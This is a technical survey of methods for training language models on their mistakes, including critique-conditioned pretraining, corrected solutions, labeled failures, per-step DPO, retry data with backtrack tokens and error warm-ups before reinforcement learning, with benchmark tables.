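*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu et al., 2026) provides the largest comparison of labels and critiques so far. A judge model rated each document and wrote a critique of one or two sentences. The researchers put either the rating, as a label, or the critique before each document, then continued pretraining a 7.5-billion-parameter model on this text. The model averaged 55.7% on eight benchmarks with critiques, 53.1% with labels and 46.8% with ordinary training. Including a favorable critique in the test prompts raised the ordinarily trained model's average to 49.6%.

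Almost all of the critiques' advantage over labels came from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, where the score rose from 41.2% to 59.5%. On the other seven benchmarks, the average gain was about 0.4 points, and on the harder MATH benchmark the score was 5.1 points lower with critiques than with labels. There is good evidence that descriptions of quality help, but much less evidence that detailed descriptions help more than short ones.

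### Why doesn't the model come to prefer bad outputs?

The loss makes bad outputs more probable only under the descriptions that go with them. Luo and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule. Let π(*o* | *x*) be the probability that the original model writes output *o* for problem *x*, and *p*(*c* | *x*, *o*) the probability that this output receives comment *c*. Training on all the triples then pushes the model toward

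$$P(o \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi(o \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, o)}{\sum_{o'} \pi(o' \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, o')}$$

Suppose the model solves the film problem in 25% of its attempts, and a reviewer labels 90% of the right solutions and 5% of the wrong ones "correct", and the rest "incorrect". Given the cue "correct", the chance of a right solution is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.0375), or about 86%. Given "incorrect", it is about 3%. Training on the $450,000 solutions teaches the model to write them under "incorrect", so it can still write something else under "correct".

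The overall chance of a right solution is still 25% when the two comments are weighted by how often each occurs. In this idealized case, conditioning sorts the outputs the model could already produce without adding better ones. Further rounds can improve on this because the model generates the new outputs under the favorable cue, so the next round starts with a larger share of right solutions.

### What depends on the cue

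A model trained with the feedback left in the text can still produce the bad behavior when prompted for it. On the MATH500 benchmark, Luo and colleagues' policy scored 68.5% when the prompt contained a favorable comment and 17.1% when it contained an unfavorable one, compared with 63.8% for the base model. A standard instruction-tuned version of the same model scored between 76% and 78% regardless of the comment. Learning from wrong answers had therefore made the policy much more likely to answer wrongly when given an unfavorable comment, an effect the standard model did not show. This may be harmless in a mathematics model, but it would be more serious if the bad outputs were dangerous instructions.

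The benefit can also disappear when the cue is missing. Cui and colleagues found that a model trained with quality labels but used without them performed about as well as one that had never seen any. Anyone who deploys such a model has to add the cue to every prompt, and the choice of cue has side effects. Luo and colleagues found that asking for a correct solution with superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code to 74.3%, but accuracy fell to 53.9%. In the online stage, comments praising concision made training unstable. Short answers earned praise, training on them made the next answers shorter, and the length kept falling. The researchers had to filter such comments out.

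A cue may also describe an output better than any in the training data. The formula above holds only for comments that occurred in training, and an output that the original model never writes has zero probability under every comment. In ALT's summary experiment, "Excellent" meant the best fifth of the model's own summaries of a post, so that fifth got the label even if all 96 summaries were poor. Hindsight experience replay has a similar limit. As *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out, it still relies on random exploration to reach the real goals, and the chance of reaching them falls exponentially with their distance from the starting point.

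Luo and colleagues hope that the model's knowledge of language will let it combine what it learns from separate pieces of feedback. An image generator can draw a banana surfing on the ocean by combining what it has learned from separate captions. Similarly, a model that has seen answers described as "correct but long-winded" and "concise but wrong" might be able to write one that is both correct and concise. This is plausible, but their benchmark scores don't separate the effect of such combination from the effect of repeated sampling and feedback.

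Self-distillation needs no cue because it trains the model to answer without the comment. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that a feedback-conditional policy treats feedback as a goal, whereas self-distillation treats it as information about whether an attempt reached its goal. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, for example, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use chatbot users' follow-up messages as the feedback.

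## Does fine-tuning on corrected mistakes improve mathematical reasoning?

LeMa, the source of the film problem, trains a model on corrections of wrong solutions to help it solve new problems. The corrections raised accuracy on school mathematics by 1.5 to 2.9 points. It is harder to establish how much of that gain comes from the mistakes.

### How LeMa builds its pairs

An and colleagues collected wrong solutions that several models, including GPT-4, had given to training questions from the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks. GPT-4 then explained and corrected each one, guided by four examples like the film problem. The researchers dropped any pair whose corrected solution still ended in a wrong answer, which left 12,523 pairs for GSM8K and 6,306 for MATH.

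Before producing data on this scale, they checked 50 pairs by hand and rated 35 excellent, 11 good and 4 poor. One of the poor pairs would pass a filter on final answers but teach a false explanation. In the problem, three friends have 152 photos in total, Tim has 100 fewer than that, Paul has ten more than Tim, and the question is how many Tom has. The wrong solution subtracts 100 from 152 and gives the resulting 52 photos to Tom instead of Tim. GPT-4 wrongly identified the subtraction as the error but still reached the right answer of 38. GPT-3.5 was much less reliable as a corrector, with nearly half of 20 corrections rated poor.

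The filter also affects which mistakes the model is trained on. On MATH, GPT-4 corrected 37.5% of LLaMA-2-70B's wrong solutions but only 8% of its own, so the data lean toward errors that a stronger model can easily fix.

The researchers mixed the GSM8K pairs with about 32,000 ordinary worked solutions, most of them also written by GPT-4. The table shows the accuracy of five models fine-tuned with and without the corrections.

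| Model | GSM8K, worked solutions only | GSM8K, with corrections | MATH, worked solutions only | MATH, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 52.6% | 54.1% | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 62.9% | 65.7% | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 68.8% | 71.7% | 19.1% | 20.4% |
| LLaMA-65B | 76.2% | 77.9% | 19.7% | 20.8% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 81.4% | 83.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% |

### How much of the gain comes from the mistakes?

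The models trained with corrections also had about 13,000 more GSM8K examples, which alone could explain the gain. An and colleagues therefore added the corrected solution from each pair to the comparison model's training data as an ordinary worked solution. Both models then trained on 45,000 examples covering the same questions. The corrections still helped four of the five models, but not LLaMA-2-7B.

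Corrections are longer than worked solutions, so a further comparison added GPT-4 solutions to the training set without corrections until both sets had 5.8 million tokens. LLaMA-2-70B scored 82.1% without corrections and 83.5% with them, while LLaMA-2-13B scored 64.2% and 65.7%. Another million tokens of worked solutions raised the larger model's score only to 82.2%, a much smaller gain than it got from corrections.

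This is a careful comparison, but the difference is small. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, 1.4 points is about 18 questions, and a score of 82% on a test of that size has a standard error of about one point. The researchers also saved each model 20 times during training, tested every version and reported the best. That inflates both scores but probably doesn't explain the gap between them, because the average of the three best versions shows a similar gap in the main experiment. However, three versions from one training run can't show how much a second run would differ. Training with corrections did score higher in all 25 of the main comparisons (five models on five benchmarks), although these aren't independent because they shared much of their training data.

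GPT-4 wrote both the corrections and most of the worked solutions, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But it doesn't show whether a model could learn as much from corrections by a teacher no stronger than itself.

Two further tests give some idea of what the corrections teach. LLaMA-2-70B did clearly worse when the researchers removed either the explanation or the corrected solution from the training pairs, while removing the number of the wrong step made less difference. The researchers also compared the probabilities that trained models assigned to right and wrong solutions to the same questions. Training with corrections widened the gap in favor of right solutions more than training on worked solutions alone. Including the errors as context, with the loss computed only on the correction, had not made the models relatively more likely to produce them.

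LeMa's larger gains are harder to interpret. LLaMA-2-70B reached 29.3% on MATH after GPT-4 wrote new variants of the questions in the correction data, but that experiment also added training data and replaced QLoRA with full fine-tuning. MetaMath-70B, a model already specialized in mathematics, rose from 82.3% to 85.4% on GSM8K, but 82.3% is its published score, not the score of a model given the same amount of extra training without corrections.

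### Can a label replace the correction?

Labeling a solution as correct or incorrect requires only the right answer, so it can be done without a model or person capable of correcting the mistakes. Tong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?*, trained models on solutions labeled this way, a method they call mistake tuning. They collected wrong answers from Google's PaLM 2 model in a dataset called CoTErrorSet, which has 558,960 questions according to the abstract and 609,432 according to the main text. The dataset includes PaLM 2's explanations of its errors, but mistake tuning doesn't use them. The method, a form of hindsight relabeling, puts [CORRECT RATIONALE] or [INCORRECT RATIONALE] before each solution and trains the model on the whole text.

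Adding labelled wrong solutions to the right ones in training raised the GSM8K accuracy of Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters from 14.3% to 18.4%. The three-billion-parameter version improved only from 23.8% to 24.3%. On AQuA, a set of five-option algebra questions, the smaller model improved from 13.1% to 18.1%, but guessing would score about 20%. The experiment also lacks a model trained on the wrong solutions without the prefixes that label them, so it can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the additional text.

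*Learning From Failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) did include that comparison. The researchers trained models as agents that solve a problem over several turns by writing down their reasoning and calling a calculator. GPT-3.5 produced the training attempts. In their negative-aware training, each question ends with a request for a correct or an incorrect solution, depending on whether the attempt succeeded. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. The last two columns show results with 10,000 failed attempts added to the training data.

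| Model and number of successful attempts | Successes only | Failures added, no label | Failures added, with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, 2,000 | 55.9% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 5,000 | 64.2% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, 2,000 | 65.2% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, 5,000 | 70.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |

In the first row, unlabeled failures account for 7.5 of the 8.7 points gained. The model evidently learned from them much as it learns from successes, since GPT-3.5's failed attempts still contain a good deal of sound reasoning. But failures were less valuable than successes. With 2,000 successes, adding 10,000 labeled failures helped the smaller model about as much as adding 3,000 more successes. For the larger model with 5,000 successes, adding unlabeled failures hurt performance, and adding labeled ones improved it by only half a point.

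The wording of the label hardly mattered. Two random strings worked as well as "correct" and "incorrect", and so did swapping the two words, because the label here only has to distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones. In the toxicity experiments with ALT, by contrast, phrases did better than new tokens with no prior meaning.

The models also learned some of the mistakes. A LLaMA-2-7B model trained on successes called its calculator incorrectly 3.6% of the time. Adding unlabeled failures raised this error rate to 10.5%, but also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 35.6% to 44.4%. With labeled failures, the error rate was 7.9% and accuracy was 46.9%. The better reasoning outweighed the extra tool errors only when the failures were of high enough quality. When Wang and colleagues took labeled failures from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B instead of GPT-3.5, adding them lowered average accuracy by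 3.2 points with 2,000 successes and by 6.2 points with 5,000.

*NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, compared the method with others on LLaMA-2-7B. Training with labeled failures gave 55.9%, compared with 51.0% for successes alone, 50.1% for Chain of Hindsight, and 49.6% for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Finding the step where a solution went wrong

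Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, offer an explanation for DPO's poor results. DPO compares a right solution $y^+$ with a wrong one $y^-$ and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where π is the model in training, π₀ the model it started from, β a constant and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This can directly make the wrong solution less probable. Like a single score in reinforcement learning, though, it pushes against the solution's correct steps as well as the faulty one.

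Correct solutions cause a related problem, because checking only the final answer doesn't catch useless steps. For example, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents twice that, so she needs $5 more. A model's solution reached $5 but included the statement that Betty needs 100 × 2 = $200 in total. Training on that solution also trains the model to write the useless step, which could lead it to a wrong answer on another problem. Setlur and colleagues tested this by inserting more such steps into correct solutions. A model trained on these performed worse than the model that had written the solutions.

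Their remedy is to give each step its own credit. From a given point in a solution, the model writes several continuations, and the share that reach the right answer estimates *Q*, the chance of success from there. A step's advantage is the change in that chance:

$$A(y_i) = Q(y_{1:i}) - Q(y_{1:i-1})$$

Suppose the model reaches $448,000 in 60% of its continuations after Step 3 of the film problem, but in only 5% after the faulty Step 4. Step 4's advantage is the difference, −0.55. The researchers call the step where a solution goes wrong the "first pit". Per-step DPO cuts the wrong solution off just after this step and uses the shortened text as the worse answer in the pair. In the idealized version, the better and worse answers differ only in their last step, so training penalizes only the faulty step. The researchers proved that this version has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement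 learning that weights each step by its advantage.

The same estimate also identifies stray steps in correct solutions. If the model often fails after writing that Betty needs $200, that step has a low advantage even though this solution reached the correct answer. Errors on MATH fell again when correct solutions cut off at such steps were added to the training data as more examples of worse answers. Per-step DPO also added more than six points to the accuracy of a model that had learned inserted stray steps.

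The "eightfold" in the paper's full title refers to data: per-step DPO performed about as well as supervised fine-tuning on eight times as many synthetic problems with solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Training on correct solutions written by the model itself was equivalent to doubling the data. The accuracy gain is much smaller than eightfold because the error rate falls slowly as synthetic data is added. In the fitted curves for supervised fine-tuning, it falls as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where *D* is the number of problems, so eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The eightfold figure also excludes the compute used to sample continuations from every step of eight wrong solutions per question.

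Standard DPO on whole solutions gave no improvement over supervised training. Per-step credit also failed when the starting model had trained for too long on a simple path-finding task. That model had memorized its training examples, so its continuations succeeded often enough to hide which step mattered. When per-step credit works, it does so without a written explanation or label. Much of the value of a written correction may therefore come from showing where the error is, although An and colleagues found that naming the step added little once the model had the explanation and the new solution.

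### Do newer models gain as well?

The early results conflict on whether the gain holds over a strong baseline. With LeMa, only the weakest model gained nothing at equal data size, whereas with labeled failures the gain nearly vanished for the larger model with the most successes.

*LEMMA* (2025) revised LeMa's format by putting the wrong solution, a reflection and a right solution in one training text, so that the model can correct itself as it writes. The right solution either repairs the error or starts over. These texts resemble retry data. The paper reports significant improvements over strong baselines.

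By contrast, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, collected mathematical solutions from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and trained other models on either the right ones or the wrong ones, with no labels or corrections. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

| Trained model | Mathematics, right solutions | Mathematics, wrong solutions | General, right solutions | General, wrong solutions |
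|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 51.1% |

In mathematics, fine-tuning with wrong solutions worked nearly as well as fine-tuning with right ones. Wrong solutions did better in two of the models, but only because of the AMC benchmark, which appears to have 40 questions, since its scores move in steps of 2.5 points. Without AMC, right solutions did at least as well for every model.

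Outside mathematics, models trained on the wrong solutions led by 10 to 15 points. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the wrong solutions, which they think keeps a model from overfitting to a few patterns of success. However, when Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the 3,660 wrong mathematical solutions by type of error, it put 2,599 under "Evaluation System". If that label refers to faults in the grading, most of the 3,660 may contain no mathematical error. Scores on the general benchmarks may also depend as much on giving a readable answer as on reasoning well. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score far higher.

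These results support the view that a failed solution can be good training text, but they don't show whether correcting it adds anything. LeMa's gain of about 1.5 points at equal training length is therefore still the clearest estimate of how much corrections help in mathematics, though it was measured on models from 2023.

Newer results agree more clearly that the choice of failures matters. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), each problem had two correct solutions. Adding one wrong solution helped, and it helped more if that solution was nearly correct than if it came from the usual mixture, though this comparison used a single random seed. *ReflectRL* (2026) found that a model gained more from reflecting on expert models' failed attempts than on its own or a weaker model's.

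The apparent conflict with per-step DPO, which relies on the model's own errors, arises because the two methods use failures differently. A model that reads or imitates a failed solution can benefit from its sound reasoning, and an expert's failed solution contains more sound reasoning. Per-step DPO makes particular steps less probable, which is useful only if the model was likely to write them.

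## Why can text with errors and corrections teach more than error-free text?

Experiments on corrected math solutions are hard to interpret because the faulty and error-free solutions differ in length, difficulty and authorship. Ye and colleagues avoided this by generating the problems, solutions, errors and corrections with a program. They could then vary the number of errors in the training text while keeping nearly everything else the same.

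### Problems written by a program

Their dataset, iGSM, imitates school word problems. In one problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. After several more statements like these, the question is how many backpacks Central High has. Numbers wrap around at 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The hard part is deciding which quantities to compute and in what order.

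Each sentence of a solution first names a quantity ("Define Central High's Film Studio as") and then computes it. The most common error is naming a quantity before computing the numbers it depends on. For example, if the number of film studios depends on the number of messenger backpacks, and the model names the film studios before computing the backpacks, the solution is wrong because the model can't delete what it has written.

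Ye and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on such problems from scratch. The medium problems needed at most 15 operations in training and up to 23 in testing. A solution counted as right only if every step was right.

### Why isn't it enough to detect the error?

When models were trained only on error-free solutions, their internal activations often indicated an error just after they made it. Ye and colleagues found this by training a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations, to predict whether the quantity the model had just named could be computed yet. The probe was 99% accurate over all quantities and detected about 60% of the model's actual errors. They suggest that errors become detectable at this point because the model must consider many candidates before it names a quantity, but can then attend to that one quantity and its inputs.

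Letting the model retry when its activations revealed an error raised accuracy only from 78% to 80% on the hardest medium problems. Whenever the probe signaled an error, the researchers deleted the sentence and had the model write a new one, up to ten times per solution. Beam search, which keeps several candidate solutions and prefers the most probable, gave no noticeable improvement even with 32 candidates. A perfect error detector would have helped much more, since even a 1% rate of false alarms and missed errors adds up over a long solution.

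### Training on retry data

To make retry data, the program starts from a clean solution. At the start of each sentence, it may insert an error, with a probability called the retry rate. The error is a quantity that cannot be computed yet, followed by a special token, [BACK]. A solution might therefore contain "Define Central High's Backpack as [BACK]" before defining a quantity that can be computed. The program can insert several errors at the same place.

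The table shows accuracy for models trained on the same number of tokens. Errors make solutions longer, so a higher retry rate meant training on fewer problems.

| Retry rate | Hardest medium problems | Hardest medium problems, errors masked | Average of all tests | Average of all tests, errors masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (error-free) | 77.7% | – | 91.8% | – |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 78.5% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
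| 0.1 | 90.6% | 87.5% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 87.8% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 94.8% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Each figure is the best result from two training runs and two ways of generating text, so all of them are somewhat high. But the gain of about 16 points on the hardest problems is far too large to come from picking the best result. Masking the errors made almost no difference on average, and at low retry rates it reduced the gain on the hardest medium problems.

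These results show that masked retry data is not equivalent to clean data. The mask covers the wrong quantity but not [BACK], so the model still learns to signal an error when it reads one. It also learns to write the right step after reading the failed one. When the researchers instead deleted a bad sentence and had the model try again, it saw exactly the same text as before and was likely to make the same choice. This probably explains much of the difference between 80% and 94%, although Ye and colleagues did not examine the internal computations behind a correction.

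### Why doesn't the model learn to make errors?

At a retry rate of 0.5, the training text contains as many wrong steps as right ones. Ye and colleagues use the example of a point with two right next steps and eight wrong ones. If each group's half of the probability is split equally among its steps, each right step has a probability of 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 and each wrong one 0.5 / 8 = 0.0625. Any right step is then four times as probable as any wrong one, so a model that writes the most probable continuation will choose a right step.

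With *m* right steps, *n* wrong ones and a retry rate *r*, the right steps stay ahead as long as

$$\frac{1-r}{m} > \frac{r}{n}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r < \frac{n}{m+n}$$

In the example, the retry rate could rise to 0.8 before the wrong steps became as likely as the right ones. This protection depends on how the model generates text, because sampling in proportion to the probabilities would still produce an error half the time. It also depends on the errors being varied. If every error were the same wrong step, that step would have a probability of 0.5, higher than that of either right step.

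The trained models behaved as this calculation predicts. In a solution of 16 sentences, a model that reproduced the training text would make about four errors at a retry rate of 0.2 and about 16 at a rate of 0.5. In their correct solutions, the trained models retried fewer than 0.3 times per problem at the lower rate and two to four times at the higher one. Their solutions also remained as short as possible, with almost no unnecessary quantities.

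Errors that are neither flagged nor corrected can instead reduce accuracy. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, used a program to change one step in GSM8K solutions and, in most versions, carry the wrong number through to the end. They then fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2-1B on the results. As the share of corrupted examples rose from zero to 100%, average accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. Small amounts may do limited harm. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), making a quarter of the solutions completely flawed lowered a two-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy by 5 points, and accuracy kept falling as the share increased.

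### Can a model learn this later, or from cheaper errors?

Most developers start from a model that someone else has pretrained, so Ye and colleagues also tried adding retry data after pretraining. They used LoRA to fine-tune a model pretrained on clean solutions. Average accuracy ranged from 85.2% to 92.9%, depending on the size of the LoRA add-on and the use of masking. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 91.8%. With the smallest add-on, masking raised the average from 85.2% to 90.5%. Full fine-tuning reached 96.9%, but it used as much retry data as a whole pretraining run, which amounts to pretraining the model a second time.

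Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is a different skill from reasoning without them and that retry data belongs in pretraining. The adapter's size can't fully explain LoRA's failure, since their largest adapter had rank 256 in a model whose matrices are 768 wide. But they adapted only the embeddings and two matrices in each attention layer, and adapting the other layers might have worked better.

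Real solutions don't come with a program that can identify impossible steps. The researchers therefore tested fake errors, made by taking a quantity from later in the same solution and inserting it early, followed by [BACK]. Some of these fake errors are valid steps that come later in the solution. Even so, the average was 95.5% at a retry rate of 0.1 and 95.1% at 0.2, close to the results with real errors. At 0.5 it fell to 74.6%, well below the error-free model.

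Ye and colleagues do not explain the collapse. Masking the fake errors left accuracy at 73.1%, so the model can't have failed mainly by imitating them. A likelier cause is the [BACK] token, which at this rate often follows a valid step and so trains the model to retract valid steps.

### How far does the result carry?

These experiments show what retry data can do under nearly ideal conditions. The program supplied unlimited new problems, the inserted errors were of the same kind as the models' own, and the corrections were always right. Each error also stopped at the name of a quantity, before any wrong number entered the solution. The $450,000 in the film problem is a harder case because it looks like a finished result. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that the models had only 124 million parameters.

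*RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a practical task, turning questions into database queries. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps for about 9,000 training queries, and the researchers inserted later steps early, as in the fake errors above. They then trained all the weights of OpenCoder, a 1.5-billion-parameter code model. Accuracy, measured by the rows the queries returned, was 54.7% with error-free steps and 58.7% with a retry rate of 0.2. All five retry rates they tried gave higher overall accuracy than error-free training, but three of the five gave lower accuracy on the most difficult questions.

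Raczkowska and colleagues' best LoRA model reached only 50.1%, which they take as confirmation that LoRA fails. But they compare it with a model that had all its weights trained on error-free steps. Without a LoRA model trained on error-free steps, the experiment can't show whether the retry data or LoRA itself caused the low score.

### Are invented errors good enough?

The clearest disagreement comes from Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four inserted errors, such as a forgotten carry. The words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step followed each error, and only the error was masked. Training on this mix improved multiplication by less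 than 5 points compared with training on clean solutions. On Sudoku, it added about 10 points for two of the models and nothing for the third.

The models had learned to correct the inserted errors much better than their own. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognized 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of those that a model trained on clean solutions naturally makes. On multiplication, it recognized 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, while it corrected 99% of the inserted ones. In a quarter of the cases that it failed to correct, it repeated the original error.

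Wu and colleagues had taken care to make the inserted errors realistic. In a check on 100 faulty multiplications per model, their error generator reproduced at least 95% of the models' actual errors within 10,000 tries. They conclude that inserting the right kinds of error isn't enough, because a model makes particular errors in particular contexts. The reason may be that an inserted error usually contradicts what the model would have written itself. The model can then detect the error by comparison and correct it by writing its own answer, which doesn't work for a natural error because the model's own answer is the error.

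That would also explain why Ye and colleagues succeeded with random errors. In iGSM, the text shows whether a quantity is ready, and naming the quantity makes the check easier, whereas checking a product is about as hard as computing it. Sudoku fits this account less well, since a wrong move is easy to check there and recognition still collapsed. The amount of training may matter too, since Wu and colleagues used 40,000 solutions in each run, while the iGSM models trained on tens of millions of text windows.

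Models can also be trained on their own errors. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They cut the model's failed attempts off halfway, had the same model continue each one several times, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. The loss covers only the continuation. Training on 6,000 of these examples raised the seven-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 30.0% to 37.5%, while training on the same number of its ordinary correct solutions raised it to 34.7%. These examples also led to higher scores than the ordinary solutions on the other six benchmarks, mostly by about a point.

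The comparison has two weaknesses. Nobody checked that the first half of a failed attempt contains an error. The recovery examples also come only from problems the model sometimes fails, while the ordinary correct solutions include easier problems, so problem difficulty could explain part of the gain.

Chen and colleagues also report that training on correct solutions stops helping as the data grow, whereas their method keeps improving. With 10,000 examples, training on correct solutions scored 30.0% on AIME 2025 and their method scored 43.3%. But their method's score depends on including second-round data, made by retrying attempts that the model had failed to correct the first time. With 10,000 first-round examples, it scored 33.3%, lower than with 6,000.

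A small pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found no reliable benefit from training models on corrections of their own errors. GPT-5.6-Sol marked the error in failed attempts by Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. A teacher that could see the reference solution then wrote corrections from that point, and the Qwen3 models trained on those that reached the right answer. The models became better at predicting unseen corrections but not consistently better at recovering from errors, which suggests that a falling loss on corrections does not prove that a model has learned to correct errors. Their broader accuracy also sometimes fell. The pilot could easily have missed a modest gain, because it used only 20 to 25 test questions and the models already scored 86% to 92% on them.

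### Training on a whole search

Retry data corrects one step at a time, but *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on entire searches, including long, failed detours. The task was the game Countdown, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Simple search programs using 12 strategies produced 500,000 searches, each written out as text with its dead ends and returns to earlier positions. Only 57% of the searches found a solution.

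A model with 250 million parameters, trained from scratch on these searches, solved 51.3% of new problems. The same kind of model trained on the shortest path to the solution for all 500,000 problems solved 25.7%. After further training on its own successes and by reinforcement learning, the search model solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the search programs could solve.

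The doubling in accuracy comes partly from the search model's extra tries. It can try many paths in one answer and succeeds if any reaches the target, while the other model gets a single try. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, therefore gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation at test time. The model trained on direct solutions used it for many independent attempts, and counted as successful if at least one was right. It then beat the model trained on searches on Countdown, but the search model still did better on hard Sudoku puzzles.

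Qin and colleagues found that the Countdown search model had copied the inefficiency of the search program it learned from. It tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the program, whereas the direct model solved most problems within ten attempts. The same calculation applies to this result and the iGSM result, although they look like opposites. A search program follows fixed rules, so its next error is predictable and can easily be the most probable continuation. Random errors are spread over many alternatives, so each one is improbable. Mixing 32 search strategies improved the search model. Leaving one step of each path unwritten also improved it, and brought it level with the direct model.

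Other work uses backtracking data to guide a separate search. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trains a model on wrong steps followed by a backtrack token. At test time, that token determines when the search returns to an earlier step, without a separate reward model.

### Errors as preparation for reinforcement learning

By 2025, developers commonly fine-tuned models to prepare them for reinforcement learning, so training on errors needed to make that later stage more effective. Qin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning consistently helped their search models. It also improved the direct models' first attempts, but those models gained less from repeated attempts.

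*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) varied the number of wrong turns in each warm-up solution and then applied the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on three puzzles. In Arc 1D, the easiest, the model must find the rule that transforms one row of numbers into another.

| Wrong turns per warm-up solution | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
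|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 3 (Sudoku: 10) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

The best number of wrong turns rises with the difficulty of the puzzle, and two other models showed broadly the same pattern. The exact numbers are less reliable, because some training runs evidently failed altogether. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 28.9% on Sudoku with five wrong turns but 0% with either one or ten.

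Warm-up solutions don't have to be correct. Cai and colleagues found that solutions with wrong answers prepared a model about as well as correct ones on most puzzles. But pairing each question with a different question's solution ruined the training. Misra and colleagues report a similar result for corrupted GSM8K solutions. After reinforcement learning, accuracy returned to about 60% regardless of the share of errors, within half a point of the model that started from clean solutions.

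Warming up on eight three-line examples of wrong addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26, did even better. The model reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 35.0% with no warm-up. Such examples can teach little beyond the layout of an answer. So for one small model on school mathematics, reinforcement learning undid the harm of uncorrected errors, and a warm-up could work well without corrections or correct arithmetic.

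## Does explaining a mistake teach more than giving the right answer?

Retry data shows a model the right step after a wrong one without explaining the change. LeMa's training pairs include an explanation, and An and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-70B learned less when they removed either the explanation or the corrected solution. An experiment to find out which of the two teaches more has to use the same mistakes and the same feedback writer throughout, and change only the text the model learns to produce. Otherwise, easier mistakes or a better writer could account for the result.

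*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with agents that call tools or talk to a user over many turns. Its method is Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT).

### How CAFT works

1. The model to be trained, called the student, attempts each training task 16 times.
2. An expert model judges every turn. If a turn is wrong, the expert writes a short critique and the action that the student should have taken.
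3. For a wrong turn, the training text keeps the wrong action as context and adds a fixed message that a coach has flagged it. The target is the critique followed by the corrected action.
4. For a right turn, the target is simply the student's own action.
5. Fine-tuning minimizes the usual loss on both kinds of example, with different weights.

If *q* is the context and *y* the target, the loss is

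$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(q,y)} w(q,y) \sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid q, y_{<j})$$

where *w* is 1 for wrong turns and 0.1 for right ones. The right turns need some weight because most of an agent's turns contain no error to comment on. On customer-service tasks, a student called Nemotron 3 Nano 4B succeeded 60.3% of the time with a weight of 0.1, 54.7% with a weight of 0.5 and 53.2% when the right turns were masked altogether.

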